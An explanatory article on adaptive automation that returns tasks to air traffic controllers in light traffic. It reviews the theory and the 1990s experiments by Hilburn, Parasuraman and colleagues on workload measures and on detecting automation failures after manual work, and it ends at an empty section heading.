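# Adaptive automation that returns tasks to air traffic controllers when traffic is light

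## What is adaptive automation, and why give tasks back to a controller?

Adaptive automation moves tasks between a person and a machine during operation, usually according to how busy the person is. The system starts these changes itself. Most automation keeps the division of labour its designers chose. In one proposed use in air traffic control, software takes on extra tasks when traffic is heavy and returns some of them to the controller when traffic is light.

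Returning tasks to a controller needs more justification than taking them over under pressure, because it asks a person to do something a machine is already doing. Advocates argue that controllers who only watch automation lose touch with the traffic, which makes them poor backups if the automation fails. Researchers have discussed adaptive automation since the 1970s, at first for pilots. Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues, who presented a digital assistant for controllers in 2026, describe adaptive automation as a way to manage swings in demand while preserving the controller's engagement, awareness and authority.

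### What a radar controller does

A radar controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace with horizontal and vertical limits. In the United States, according to AVweb's *Air Route Traffic Control*, 22 centres handle the traffic between airports, and a small team usually staffs each of their sectors. The radar controller talks to the pilots, while a data controller coordinates with neighbouring sectors and monitors upcoming traffic. Extra staff join them in busy periods, so the job already adapts to workload through staffing rather than software.

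SKYbrary's *The Area Controller*, a reference article for aviation professionals, reduces the controller's work to a loop of scanning, planning and executing, repeated until a colleague takes over the position. Scanning means watching the display and predicting conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft that will come too close to each other if nobody intervenes. Planning means choosing a fix, such as a new heading or altitude for one of the aircraft. To execute the plan, the controller issues clearances (instructions and permissions to pilots) and then checks that the aircraft comply. Before a flight enters the next sector, that sector's controller has to accept it, and the first controller often has to adjust its heading or altitude. An emergency can interrupt any of this work at any time.

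Software can take over parts of every step. *State of the Art report* (Berberian, 2016), a review for a European project on controllers who monitor automation, uses four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. At a sector, software could merge radar, flight plans and weather; predict conflicts; pick a solution; and transmit the clearance. Each stage has its own level of automation, from none to all of the task. A conflict detector that can't send anything to an aircraft has a high level of automation for analysis and none for action. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) makes a similar division but combines acquisition and analysis. Adaptive automation can therefore give back some stages of a task without the others. For example, the controller could resume looking for conflicts while software went on transmitting the clearances.

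According to the National Research Council, the pressure to automate comes from the need for safety and efficiency, the availability of the technology, and the wish to support controllers. Berberian, writing when air traffic was growing by around 5% a year, expected controllers to move from actively controlling traffic to supervising, and to step in only in exceptional cases.

### Two sources of underload

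Underload is a level of demand so low that attention and performance suffer. It can arise in two ways. The first is light traffic. At three in the morning a sector may have four aircraft on well-separated routes, and even a controller without automation has little to do. The second is automation in a busier sector. There may be fifteen aircraft, but if software finds the conflicts, proposes the solutions and arranges the transfers, the controller has little to do even though plenty is happening. Controllers also make errors in light traffic, and researchers still debate why.

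A controller's workload is roughly the number of aircraft multiplied by the work that each one leaves for a person. Adaptive automation can change only the work per aircraft. Looking for conflicts among fifteen aircraft is a substantial job, but among four it may take only a few seconds of thought every so often. A system that returns tasks when traffic is light therefore returns them when they involve the least work. It can undo the idleness that automation causes, but it can do much less about idleness caused by light traffic.

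### Being out of the loop

A person is out of the loop when they have watched automation so passively that they are slow or poor at noticing trouble or taking over. The loop is a control loop, which Berberian describes as having a desired state, a means of moving the system towards that state, and feedback on whether the move worked. A controller completes the loop once by spotting a conflict, turning one of the aircraft and watching the display to see the gap open. Each repetition also refreshes the controller's situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. When software runs the loop, the controller can look at the same display for an hour without having to predict anything. The job then becomes a test of vigilance, the ability to keep attention on a task over a long period.

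*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) cites an estimate that a fighter pilot who continuously watches an automated function can intervene about one second after it fails, while a pilot who is busy with something else needs several seconds. The busy pilot must first notice the failure, identify it and decide what to do. So unreliable automation of a critical task frees the pilot's attention only if he stops watching it, which is dangerous.

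Accidents are weaker evidence than they look. Berberian's examples include Air France 447 in 2009 and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979. The Air France crew failed to diagnose the situation after ice blocked the speed probes and the autopilot disconnected. At Three Mile Island, a valve had stuck open, but a panel light suggested it was closed because the light showed only that the valve had been ordered to close. Both crews struggled when automatic equipment failed, but a misleading light would fool an active operator too, and more practice at the task would not have fixed the light.

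### Terms

Designers fix static automation's share of the work in advance. A conflict detector that runs all day in a sector regardless of traffic is static. With adaptive automation, the system initiates changes to its share during operation. In *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, Morrison (1993) distinguishes adaptive from static automation by its ability to turn itself on or off, with or without the operator's explicit consent. A system that proposes a switch and waits for approval is therefore still adaptive. With adaptable automation, the person initiates the change, as when a controller presses a key to get help.

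Adaptive automation can shift work to the machine or back to the person. Adaptive aiding is extra machine help for a limited time, usually when workload is high. A hand-back is the temporary return of an automated task to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn call this adaptive task allocation to the human (ATA-H) in a paper in *Automation Technology and Human Performance*, a conference volume edited by Scerbo and Mouloua (1998). Older literature uses these terms less strictly, and the 1992 report uses "adaptive aiding" as another name for adaptive automation in general. The trigger is the measurement or event that makes the system change the division of work.

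The term "clumsy automation" describes automation that helps when help is least needed and adds work when the person is busiest. The standard example is the flight management system, the computer that steers an airliner along its route. Pilots often have to reprogram it extensively during the approach to landing, when they have the least time, yet it does little to even out their workload during the quiet hours of cruise.

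### From Rouse to the 1992 report

Parasuraman and colleagues trace the idea to William Rouse, who proposed it in 1976 and a year later outlined a scheme for allocating tasks according to the operator's workload from moment to moment. Rouse recalled that pilots' comments in 1974 and 1975 ranged from thoughtful caution to ridicule, but had become fairly positive by 1987.

Early experiments tested ways to help a busy person. In *Studies of dynamic task allocation in an aerial search environment*, Morris, Rouse and Ward (1988) had people do two computer tasks at once, identifying targets and correcting a continuous tracking error. A computer aid could take over the target identification. One condition had no aid. In the others, either the participants decided when to use it (adaptable automation) or the system did (adaptive automation). An earlier study by Morris and Rouse had found that adaptive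 help with locating targets improved performance in a simulated aerial search.

Hancock, Chignell and Lowenthal took a different route in 1985. They proposed connecting physiological signals from the operator to an intelligent subsystem that would reallocate tasks. Two of the three set out the reasoning behind such a system in a companion paper. Chignell and Hancock, in *Knowledge-Based Load Leveling and Task Allocation in Human-Machine Systems*, start from the mismatch between what a task demands and what the person has available at that moment. Write it as

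m(t) = D(t) − C(t),

where D is demand and C is capacity. People tolerate a fair amount of mismatch in either direction. Above an upper limit they are overloaded, below a lower limit they are underloaded, and performance drops in both cases. The mechanism would treat m as an error signal, much as a thermostat treats the gap between actual and desired temperature, and would reallocate or restructure tasks to bring m back between the limits. This is where handing work back gets its rationale. If the only danger were overload, there would never be a reason to take a task away from a machine that does it well.

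Chignell and Hancock also recognized that switching tasks between person and machine would help only in limited circumstances. Both must be able to do the task adequately. In their example, cruise control can manage a car's speed on an open freeway, but the driver should manage it in city traffic. If the overall job is very easy, any allocation works, and if it is hard enough to tax person and machine together, none does. It was unclear how to measure the mismatch, since the available measures of mental workload also pick up the person's emotional response to the task. When they wrote, nobody had built an interface that reallocated tasks in this way. In *Mental Workload Dynamics in Adaptive Interface Design*, Hancock and Chignell (1988) then described workload in more detail, plotting it against the time available for action, the perceived distance from the goal and the effort needed to get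 there.

In a 1992 report for the US Navy, Parasuraman, Bahri, Deaton, Morrison and Barnes combined these ideas with the growing list of complaints about cockpit automation, which included loss of awareness, fading manual skills and pilots reduced to passive monitors. They proposed that adaptive automation could preserve the benefits of automation and reduce these problems by keeping the pilot's workload from getting too low as well as too high. They acknowledged that most design guidance rested on "armchair" analysis, and that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the advantage in a laboratory, a simulator or a cockpit. They were writing about fighters, but noted that boredom was probably more of a problem in airliners; in that respect, a controller on a quiet night shift is a better candidate for adaptive automation than a fighter pilot.

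### The argument for handing tasks back

Put together, the case is a chain, and each link could fail without the others:

1. Passive watching weakens attention and the mental picture of the traffic.
2. Doing the task restores them.
3. Light traffic is when the controller has the capacity to do it.

Researchers test whether passive monitoring impairs people by comparing those who perform a task with those who only monitor it, measuring how quickly each group notices a failure and how well its members can describe the situation. The 1992 report reviewed several such studies, with conflicting results. Wickens and Kessel (1981) had people either do a tracking task by hand or watch a machine do it. The watchers were slower to notice when the behaviour of the controls suddenly changed. Idaszak (1989) likewise found that people who controlled a simulated industrial process caught alarms and out-of-range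 values faster than people who only monitored it. However, the monitoring group also had to watch a nature video and answer questions about it, so monitoring alone may not explain the difference. Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) got the opposite result. Their participants either assigned simulated customers to queues or checked assignments they believed a computer had made, and they caught more errors when checking. This study was also flawed, because the assignments were replayed from each participant's own earlier session, so people were seeing the difficult cases a second time. Kibbe and Wilson (1989), in three experiments with a simulated electronic warfare display, found no difference in how much people remembered from the display.

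Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that the deficit might be confined to continuous tracking, where operators feel a change through their hands before they see it. If so, it might not apply to air traffic controllers, who do not steer anything by hand and whose search for conflicts is closer to the queueing task than to the tracking task. The 1992 evidence therefore supported the first link better for pilots than for controllers.

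Testing whether doing the task restores abilities that decline during monitoring requires a different experiment, because an advantage seen during manual control could vanish once the automation resumes. The experiment would give one group a period of manual work, return the task to the machine for everybody, and check whether that group then catches more failures than a group that only watched. It would also need to measure how long any benefit lasts. If the benefit fades within five minutes, the controller would need to do the task most of the time, and the automation would do little of it.

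The obvious way to test timing is to hand the same task back to some people in light traffic and to others in heavy traffic, while measuring workload and performance on their other tasks. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn built their 1998 model of workload-matched automation around this comparison. Workload does rise with traffic. Hilburn, in another paper in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, reported that working controllers' pupils, which widen with mental effort, were 7% wider in heavy simulated traffic than in light. But low demand does not always mean spare capacity. In Chignell and Hancock's terms, D falls when traffic thins out, but C may fall too if the controller is tired. At the end of a night shift, handling four aircraft and one more task could be difficult. An experiment with rested volunteers in the middle of the day would not show this effect.

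### An hour at a sector

In a hypothetical sector, software normally looks for conflicts, and the controller solves them, talks to the pilots and arranges transfers to neighbouring sectors. The aircraft counts and switching points below are invented for illustration.

| Time | Aircraft | Finding conflicts | Working out solutions | Routine transfers | Final decisions and clearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
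| 14:00 | 9 | Software | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| 14:15 | 16 | Software | Software proposes | Software | Controller |
| 14:35 | 10 | Software | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| 14:45 | 5 | Controller | Controller | Controller | Controller |
| 14:55 | 9 | Software | Controller | Controller | Controller |

At 14:15 a wave of arrivals triggers adaptive aiding. The software suggests a heading or altitude for each conflict and handles routine transfers, while the controller accepts or rejects the suggestions and keeps talking to the pilots. By 14:35 the wave has passed and the extra help ends, whereas static automation would continue it for the rest of the hour.

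Ten minutes later only five aircraft remain, and the system hands the search for conflicts back to the controller, who now has to compare routes and altitudes and work out where each aircraft will be in ten minutes. Two of the flights are due to cross at the same altitude, so the controller moves one of them up. At 14:55 four more aircraft check in, and the software takes over the search again. If the argument is correct, those ten minutes of work should make this controller quicker to notice a conflict the software misses than a colleague who left the search to the software for the whole hour.

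## What did Hilburn's experiments with air traffic controllers show?

In the mid-1990s Brian Hilburn and colleagues at NLR, the Dutch national aerospace laboratory, gave air traffic controllers a decision aid in simulated Dutch airspace. With the aid, controllers noticed sooner when an aircraft had not replied to an instruction, and their pupils and heart rhythms indicated less mental work. But they rated their own workload higher with the aid. In 1997 Hilburn, Jorna, Byrne and Parasuraman tried switching the aid on only in heavy traffic, and concluded from the physiological data that moving tasks between person and machine can keep workload under control.

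### The aid and the simulations

The aid in Hilburn's experiments was the Descent Advisor, which works out the best descent path for each arriving aircraft. It is one of three tools in NASA's Center TRACON Automation System, which helps controllers schedule and sequence arrivals. The Descent Advisor was a serious candidate for everyday use, and by 1998 several control centres were running field trials of it.

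The NLR controllers worked with three levels of help. At the lowest level, they had only the traffic display and looked for conflicts themselves. At the next, the software pointed out the conflicts it predicted. At the highest, it also proposed a way to resolve them. The experimenters tested these levels in both low and high traffic to separate the effect of the help from the effect of the traffic.

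Even the highest level of automation left a lot to the controller. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) reproduces a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, running from no computer assistance to a computer that ignores the human. The computer suggests one course of action at step four and acts by itself, then informs the person, at step seven. The NLR results therefore apply to controllers who get advice, and much less to those who watch software run the sector.

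Hilburn's colleague P.G.A.M. Jorna summarized the experiments in Scerbo and Mouloua's conference volume. Before the results came in, handing conflict detection to software could plausibly have either reduced or increased the controller's workload. The controller would have one less task, but would still be responsible for separating the aircraft and would have to review whatever the software proposed. A controller could avoid the extra reviewing by accepting every proposal, but would then be out of the loop.

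The controllers sent their clearances by datalink, a digital message system that replaces the radio. Occasionally a simulated aircraft failed to acknowledge a clearance, and the experimenters timed how long the controller took to notice. With datalink, the controller has to spot a missing reply on the screen while doing everything else, instead of hearing silence on the radio. Timing this is useful because the more obvious measures of performance don't work well. Hilburn pointed out that controllers so rarely let aircraft get too close together, even in a laboratory, that counting these events reveals little about which tool is better.

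### What the workload measures capture

Researchers have no agreed definition of mental workload. According to the National Research Council, they have variously equated it with the demands of the task, the effort a person makes to meet them, the person's performance, the state of the body, or the person's own impression of the effort. The NLR team measured several of these at once, so its results could conflict.

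Pupils mainly respond to light, but they also widen slightly with mental effort. Hilburn thought air traffic control was a good setting for using pupil diameter to measure workload because experimenters can keep the lighting steady without making the work unrealistic. A bright new window on the screen could still make the pupils shrink, which would look like a drop in workload. Tests of an aid that adds information to the display therefore need a second measure that doesn't depend on light.

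**Heart rate variability.** The time between heartbeats varies slightly. At sixty beats a minute, successive intervals might be 0.96, 1.03, 1.05 and 0.97 seconds. Analysts split this variation into faster and slower oscillations and measure the strength of those near 0.1 hertz, or one cycle every ten seconds. These oscillations come from the body's short-term regulation of blood pressure and weaken as mental workload rises, so higher variability suggests lower workload. Breathing and speech also affect heart rhythm, but screen brightness should matter much less than it does for pupil size.

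**Scanning entropy.** Eye trackers record where a controller looks, and entropy expresses how unpredictable the pattern is. In its simplest form,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of glances that land on area i of the display. If a controller divides glances equally among four areas, H is 2 bits. If 70% go to one area and 10% to each of the others, H falls to about 1.36 bits. Entropy is harder to interpret than the other two measures. A controller under pressure might settle into a fixed routine, which lowers it, or might jump from one problem to another, which raises it.

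After a run, the controllers rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Because frustration is part of the score, an irritating tool can raise the score even when the work is no harder.

The physiological measures clearly respond to traffic. In another NLR experiment, which Hilburn described in the same volume, controllers worked low and high traffic with three versions of a datalink display. In high traffic, heart rate variability fell (F(1,9) = 57.4, p < .001) and pupils widened (F(1,7) = 51.8, p < .001). Each controller worked both traffic levels, so the degrees of freedom imply about ten people in the heart rate analysis and eight in the pupil analysis.

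Differences between the displays were harder to detect. One version let controllers combine several instructions in one message and showed the aircraft's replies as icons. Heart rate variability indicated significantly lower workload with this version than with the baseline, which required separate messages and listed the replies in a table. The pupil data also suggested lower workload, but not conclusively. With so few participants, these measures can detect a large change in traffic more easily than a modest improvement in a tool.

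### Less work for the body and faster detection

In the Descent Advisor simulations, heart rate variability and pupil size both changed with traffic as expected. With automation, heart rate variability rose and pupils got smaller, both signs of lower workload. This agreement is valuable because the two measures have different weaknesses. Screen brightness could explain the smaller pupils, but probably not the change in heart rhythm. Jorna reports these results as consistent but gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to say how much work the aid saved.

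Controllers also noticed unacknowledged clearances faster with automation. This fits the theory that people have limited attention to divide among their tasks. The National Research Council explains that automating one task helps with another only if the two compete for the same mental resources, or if the first ties up something the second needs, such as the eyes. A controller can scan the radar display while talking to a pilot, but can't easily talk while listening to another controller. Searching for conflicts and watching for replies both require looking at the screen, so automating the search should help controllers notice missing replies.

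This result is not evidence that automation keeps controllers alert to its own failures, because a missing reply is unrelated to whether the Descent Advisor is working. A controller who trusted the aid completely and never checked it might get the best score, having the most time to watch for replies, but might also be the last to notice a conflict that the aid had missed.

Jorna used the response times as an indication of situation awareness, defined for this purpose as awareness of communications and aircraft status. This definition is narrow because a controller can know which aircraft have replied without having a good idea of where they will be in ten minutes. The controller would need that idea of future positions if the aid failed.

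### Why the ratings went the other way

The controllers rated their workload higher with automation. Jorna suspected they assumed that "more tools must mean more work", and warned that such beliefs can change how people use automation. On this view, the aid saved effort but the controllers didn't recognize it.

One less dismissive explanation is that an aid that proposes solutions can take a lot of effort to use well. The National Research Council describes an operator who works out a solution, compares it with the computer's, and then chooses between them. This takes more thought than working out one solution and using it. Bert Ruitenberg, who presented the views of the international controllers' federation in Scerbo and Mouloua's volume, noted that automated systems often require extra data entry and retrieval, which can increase workload during the busy periods when the systems were supposed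 to reduce it.

Watching can also be hard work. The National Research Council cites research by Joel Warm and colleagues showing that people find vigilance tasks about as demanding as problem solving and decision making, though psychologists once thought these tasks undemanding because they are boring. If the aid turned part of the controllers' job from searching into checking, they might really have found it more tiring.

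However, all three explanations involve real mental effort, which should have shown up in the pupils and heart rhythm. Those signs may have been outweighed by easier periods, because physiological recordings cover a whole run, while a rating made afterwards may depend heavily on its worst few minutes. An aid that made most of the hour easier but a few decisions harder could lower the average measured effort and still leave the controller remembering hard work. Frustration could also explain the difference, because it can raise a NASA-TLX score without much change in effort. The published summary doesn't show which of these explanations is correct.

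A later NLR experiment, which did not involve a decision aid, also found a difference between pupil size and controllers' own reports of workload. Hilburn, Bakker, Pekela and Parasuraman tested free flight, a proposal to let aircraft choose and change their own routes with little intervention from the ground. Working controllers handled the same airspace in three ways: conventional control, free flight in which aircraft announced their manoeuvres beforehand, and free flight in which they did not. According to Hilburn, pupil size suggested that free flight might reduce workload and that the announcements might reduce it further, especially in light traffic. In heavy traffic, however, the controllers reported less workload when aircraft did not announce their manoeuvres.

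The pupil differences between the three conditions were only a trend, so part of this disagreement may be noise. But as in the Descent Advisor result, the controllers gave higher ratings when they had more information to deal with, even though, judging by their pupils, the information seemed to help.

Other experiments show that automation doesn't always raise people's ratings of their workload. The National Research Council cites a 1993 study by Parasuraman in which people performed several flight tasks while automation took over one of them from time to time. They still had to supervise the automated task, but they did better on the others and rated their workload lower. In a survey by Earl Wiener, a third of the airline pilots who flew highly automated aircraft agreed that automation reduces workload, and just as many disagreed.

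A more recent air traffic study from Delft University of Technology, *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, had less encouraging results. It tested a system that offered solutions once a controller had made too many decisions that complicated the traffic. Control was safer and more efficient with the system than without it, but participants became more frustrated the more it intervened, and their workload ratings did not improve.

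The Descent Advisor was worth having by the physiological measures, but controllers rated it a burden, so a designer has to decide which evidence to act on. Hilburn concluded that designers need both kinds of evidence. If using a tool is optional, controllers who don't notice its benefit may leave it off and never get that benefit.

### Help only in heavy traffic

Most earlier evidence for adaptive automation came from laboratory tasks such as steering a cursor or monitoring dials. The 1997 experiment applied the idea to air traffic control, where the work is mostly prediction and planning. It compared an adaptive schedule, which switched the Descent Advisor on when traffic was heavy, with two fixed schedules, one in which controllers always worked manually and one in which they always had the aid.

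A calculation with invented figures illustrates what to expect from each schedule. Suppose each aircraft takes three units of mental work without the aid and two with it.

| Schedule | Light traffic (5 aircraft) | Heavy traffic (15 aircraft) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always manual | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Always aided | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Aided only in heavy traffic | 15 | 30 | 15 |

Workload varies least under the adaptive schedule. It relieves the controller at the peak as much as permanent help does, but doesn't reduce the workload further when traffic is light. It is the best of the three for keeping workload between an upper and a lower limit, although permanent help produces the least work overall.

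Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn later summarized the result in similar terms. By the physiological measures, controllers benefited significantly more when the aid was available only in heavy traffic than when it was available all the time or only in light traffic.

In heavy traffic, however, pupil diameter was about the same whether the controllers always worked manually or always had the aid. The toy calculation predicts a big difference, 45 units against 30, and the earlier simulations had found smaller pupils with automation. Hilburn and colleagues suggested a ceiling effect, meaning that pupils may already have been so wide that additional workload could hardly widen them further.

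The summary also reports an advantage for the adaptive schedule over permanent help, which is more surprising. In heavy traffic, both schedules give the controller the same tool and the same aircraft, so the workload measurements should match if workload depends only on what is happening at that moment.

There are a few ways this could happen:

- The manual work in light traffic might have given the controllers a better picture of the sector, which then made the heavy traffic easier.
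- The arrival of the aid just as traffic built up might have encouraged them to make more use of it.
- The advantage might lie in a steadier workload across the session, as in the last column of the table, with no real difference at the peak.

The first possibility would matter most to anyone who wants to hand tasks back, because the benefit of manual work would have continued after the work ended. The third would not be evidence about involvement. Measurements from the heavy period alone could distinguish the third from the other two, but distinguishing the first from the second would require testing what the controllers knew about the traffic.

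The toy calculation also leaves out the controller's own adjustments. In 1971 Jean-Claude Sperandio found that controllers spend less time on each aircraft when traffic increases unexpectedly. The National Research Council adds that they can postpone less important jobs, put aircraft into holding patterns, or ask a colleague to take over a task. The work per aircraft therefore shrinks when the sector is busy and can expand when it is quiet, rather than staying at three units. Because controllers already do some of the smoothing that adaptive automation is meant to provide, the gain from automation is smaller than the gain shown in the table.

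### Giving up some of the savings

Hilburn and colleagues cautioned that although automation can reduce workload, designers might have to give up some of that reduction to keep the controller involved. In the toy example, permanent help cuts the work in light traffic from 15 units to 10, and the adaptive schedule gives up that reduction. This does little harm because the controller has capacity to spare. Making the controller do part of the conflict search in heavy traffic as well, for the sake of involvement, would add work when the controller has the least spare capacity.

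The case for dilution depends on the idea that workload can be too low, and records of operational errors offer some support. In a review of 217 air traffic incidents described by the National Research Council, the Canadian Aviation Safety Board attributed 60% of the system errors to lapses in controllers' planning, judgement or attention, and most of the operational errors happened when traffic was not complex.

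To show that low workload causes errors, the board would have had to compare the number of errors with the hours that controllers spent at each level of traffic. If a sector is quiet for most of the day, most errors could happen in quiet periods even if controllers were less likely to make one in a quiet hour than in a busy one. The Canadian record does at least show that controllers still make errors when their workload is light.

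Even if some manual control is worthwhile, the 1997 experiment doesn't show how much, because it measured the workload that manual periods added but not the involvement they were supposed to produce.

Most importantly, the comparison did not test whether manual work in light traffic made controllers better at detecting failures later, after the software had resumed searching for conflicts. Lower workload doesn't establish this, because a controller with small pupils and a calm heartbeat might be managing the traffic comfortably or might have stopped paying attention to it.

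The evidence on later detection came from a simulated aircraft cockpit, where Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy temporarily returned an engine-monitoring task to the people supervising its automation. In their 1998 paper, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn noted that earlier studies had shown the benefits of extra help and of handing tasks back separately, and they tested the two together with 24 pilots in a flight simulation.

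## Does a spell of manual work help people detect automation failures later?

In flight simulations in the 1990s, people who did a monitoring task by hand for ten minutes later caught about twice as many automation failures as people who had only watched. The gain shrank with time, and a second spell of manual work restored it. However, the groups were small, most of the evidence comes from one circle of researchers, and a larger experiment in 2013 found no significant effect.

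### How many failures people miss when they only watch

Most of these experiments used versions of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA desktop flight simulation. Participants simultaneously correct a drifting cursor (tracking), switch pumps on and off to keep the fuel balanced, and watch engine gauges for malfunctions. In the failure-detection experiments, software monitored the gauges, but the experimenters programmed it to miss some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

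Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh first measured how well people detect automation failures. According to a summary in Morrison's 1993 report, their participants, who were not pilots, caught over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves, but only about 32% of the ones the software missed. The decline appeared after about 20 minutes of automation and was worst when people had other manual tasks to do. Experienced pilots' detection rate fell less, from about 70% to 55%.

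The participants were busy with the tracking and fuel tasks the whole time, so they were not underloaded in the usual sense. They neglected only the third task, which software was supposed to be doing. A controller with four aircraft and nothing to do may miss things for a different reason.

### Ten minutes by hand

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether temporarily returning a task to manual control could reverse the decline in people's detection of automation failures. Participants worked three 30-minute sessions, each divided into three 10-minute blocks. They did the tracking and fuel-management tasks by hand throughout, while software monitored the engine.

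In one group, everybody took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. The researchers called this hand-back "model-based" because it relied on a general prediction that monitoring would be poor by then, whatever each person's performance. In a "performance-based" group, the system handed the task back only to people whose detection had fallen short of a set standard. In the control groups, the software ran the task throughout. Participants in every group detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual spell, when the software was running the engine task again, both hand-back groups detected significantly more failures than the controls.

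Two papers in Morrison's report appear to describe the same experiment. Eighteen non-pilots took part, an average of six per group.

| Period | Hand-back groups | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 minutes, automated | about 35% | about 35% |
| First ten minutes after the software resumed | about 60% | about 30% |

One paper also gives an average detection rate of about 62% for the two hand-back groups. The wording could instead mean a 62% improvement, which would put detection at about 57%, so the choice of reading makes little difference. The papers differ on whether there were three sessions or four.

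Both groups were back under automation when the researchers measured this difference, so the benefit outlasted the manual work. The gap of 30 percentage points is large but imprecise, because each group had only six people. If one person went from catching 10% of failures to catching all of them, the group's average would rise by 15 points.

The researchers also tried the model-based hand-back with experienced pilots. Pilots who did and did not receive it had performed equally well beforehand, but those who received it did significantly better afterwards. The pilots started from a higher level than the non-pilots, so inexperience alone doesn't explain the benefit.

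The experiment provides weaker evidence on whether to return the task to everybody or only to poor performers. The performance standard was 57% and people were averaging about 35%, so most of the performance-based group probably got the task back anyway. If so, the two groups had nearly the same treatment, which would explain why they improved by similar amounts.

### Repeating the hand-back

Because the benefit faded, the same researchers gave another group of non-pilots two hand-backs, one in the fifth block and one in the eighth. This group detected failures significantly better in the automated blocks that followed than they had before the first hand-back. The researchers argued that repeated hand-backs could sustain the benefit over long periods, and that designers could base the schedule on the detection rate they wanted, with higher rates requiring more frequent manual work. The results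 show that the effect can be repeated, but two hand-backs are weak evidence that it can be sustained over long periods.

On this schedule, people did the task by hand for ten minutes in every thirty. People also miss malfunctions when they do the task by hand, and the detection rates for automation failures don't include those misses.

Suppose the software catches a share r of all malfunctions. Using the rates for non-pilots, a person who only watches catches 32% of the rest, so together they catch

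r + 0.32(1 − r).

With hand-backs, the person catches 75% of everything for a third of the time. For the other two thirds, the software catches r and the person catches about 60% of the rest. The average is

⅓ × 0.75 + ⅔ × [r + 0.60(1 − r)].

| Share the software catches by itself | Total caught, always automated | Total caught, ten minutes by hand in every thirty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 78% |
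| 80% | 86% | 86% |
| 95% | 97% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% |

Hand-backs on this schedule reduce total missed malfunctions only if the software catches less than about 80% of them. With better software, the manual spells add more misses than they prevent afterwards. The calculation favors hand-backs by assuming that the 60% rate holds for the full twenty minutes.

The software could keep running in the background during the manual spell and alert the person to anything they miss. The person would then get the practice without the extra misses, but might try less hard if they knew about the alerts. The calculation also leaves out a complete breakdown of the software, when being able to take over smoothly could matter much more than a few percentage points of detection.

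### Combining hand-backs with help

The 1996 experiment only returned tasks to people. In their 1998 paper, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn proposed a model that combines this with adaptive aiding. In the model, automation helps when a person's workload peaks and returns tasks when it dips. They called this workload-matched adaptive automation. If the model is right, helping when workload is low or returning a task when it is high should do little good, or even harm, which would be a form of clumsy automation.

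They tested it with 24 pilots aged 21 to 35 from Embry-Riddle, an aeronautical university. Ten were qualified to fly on instruments. In their version of the task battery, a realistic engine display with colour-coded safe, warning and danger zones replaced the artificial dials. The hour-long session began and ended with 20 minutes of difficult tracking, with 20 easier minutes in between, to imitate the demands of takeoff, cruise and landing.

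The help was a simulated altitude hold that took over the vertical part of the tracking, so that pilots had to correct the cursor in only one direction. The hand-back returned the engine display to manual control. Warning signals on the display came before and after each change. The researchers assigned eight pilots at random to each of three groups:

| Group | Minutes 0–20, difficult tracking | Minutes 20–40, easy tracking | Minutes 40–60, difficult tracking |
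|---|---|---|---|
| Workload-matched | Altitude hold | Engine task by hand from minute 25 to 35 | Altitude hold |
| Reversed ("clumsy") | Engine task by hand | Altitude hold | Engine task by hand |
| Control | No change | No change | No change |

The workload-matched group did better than the other two groups at tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring (p < .01 for each), and rated its workload lower (p < .05). The largest benefit was in detecting automation failures (p < .001), and this benefit continued into the last 20 minutes, when engine monitoring was automated again. The reversed group did no better than the control group, and did worse on some measures.

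The paper says that tracking error was significantly "lower" in the difficult phases than in the easy one, but this word is almost certainly a misprint for "higher". The paper goes on to say that performance and workload followed the expected pattern and that the manipulation succeeded, which would make no sense if pilots had tracked more accurately when tracking was harder.

### Timing was not the only difference

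The researchers included the reversed group to show that the benefit came from good timing and not simply from having help. But reversing the schedule also halved the time with altitude hold, from 40 minutes across both difficult phases in the matched group to 20 minutes in the reversed group. The extra help could explain at least some of the matched group's better tracking and lower workload.

The amount of manual work probably differed as well. The matched group had one ten-minute hand-back. The reversed group had hand-backs in two phases, but the paper doesn't give their length. This group would have monitored the engines manually for 20 minutes if each hand-back lasted ten minutes, or 40 if each lasted a whole phase. Ten minutes seems more likely, because the paper reports how well this group detected automation failures, and pilots who did the engine task by hand for a whole phase would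 have had no automation to check during that phase.

The timing of the hand-backs matters too. The earlier work found that detection declines after about 20 minutes of automation. The reversed group received its first hand-back within those 20 minutes, possibly before detection had declined much. Its second came in the final phase, which left little time for any benefit to show. The matched group received its hand-back at minute 25, which was about the right time to correct a decline and left 25 minutes to measure the result.

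The lasting gain is also harder to interpret than in the 1996 experiment. In the final phase, the matched group had both a recent hand-back and altitude hold, while the control group had neither. Altitude hold makes tracking easier, which leaves more attention for the engine display, and Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had already found that people are worse at catching the software's failures when they have other manual work to do. Altitude hold alone could therefore have improved detection in those last 20 minutes. Comparing the matched group's first and last phases would separate the two effects, since the pilots had altitude hold in both but had done the manual work only before the last. The paper describes the benefit as carrying over from the manual period, which suggests the hand-back mattered, but it reports no separate test of this.

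A cleaner experiment would give every group the same number of minutes of help and of manual work, and vary only the timing. It would also include groups that received only help or only manual work. The 1998 study is good evidence that one combined schedule worked better than another, but weaker evidence that matching the schedule to workload was the reason. The 1996 experiment is still the better test of the hand-back alone.

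### Why would the benefit last?

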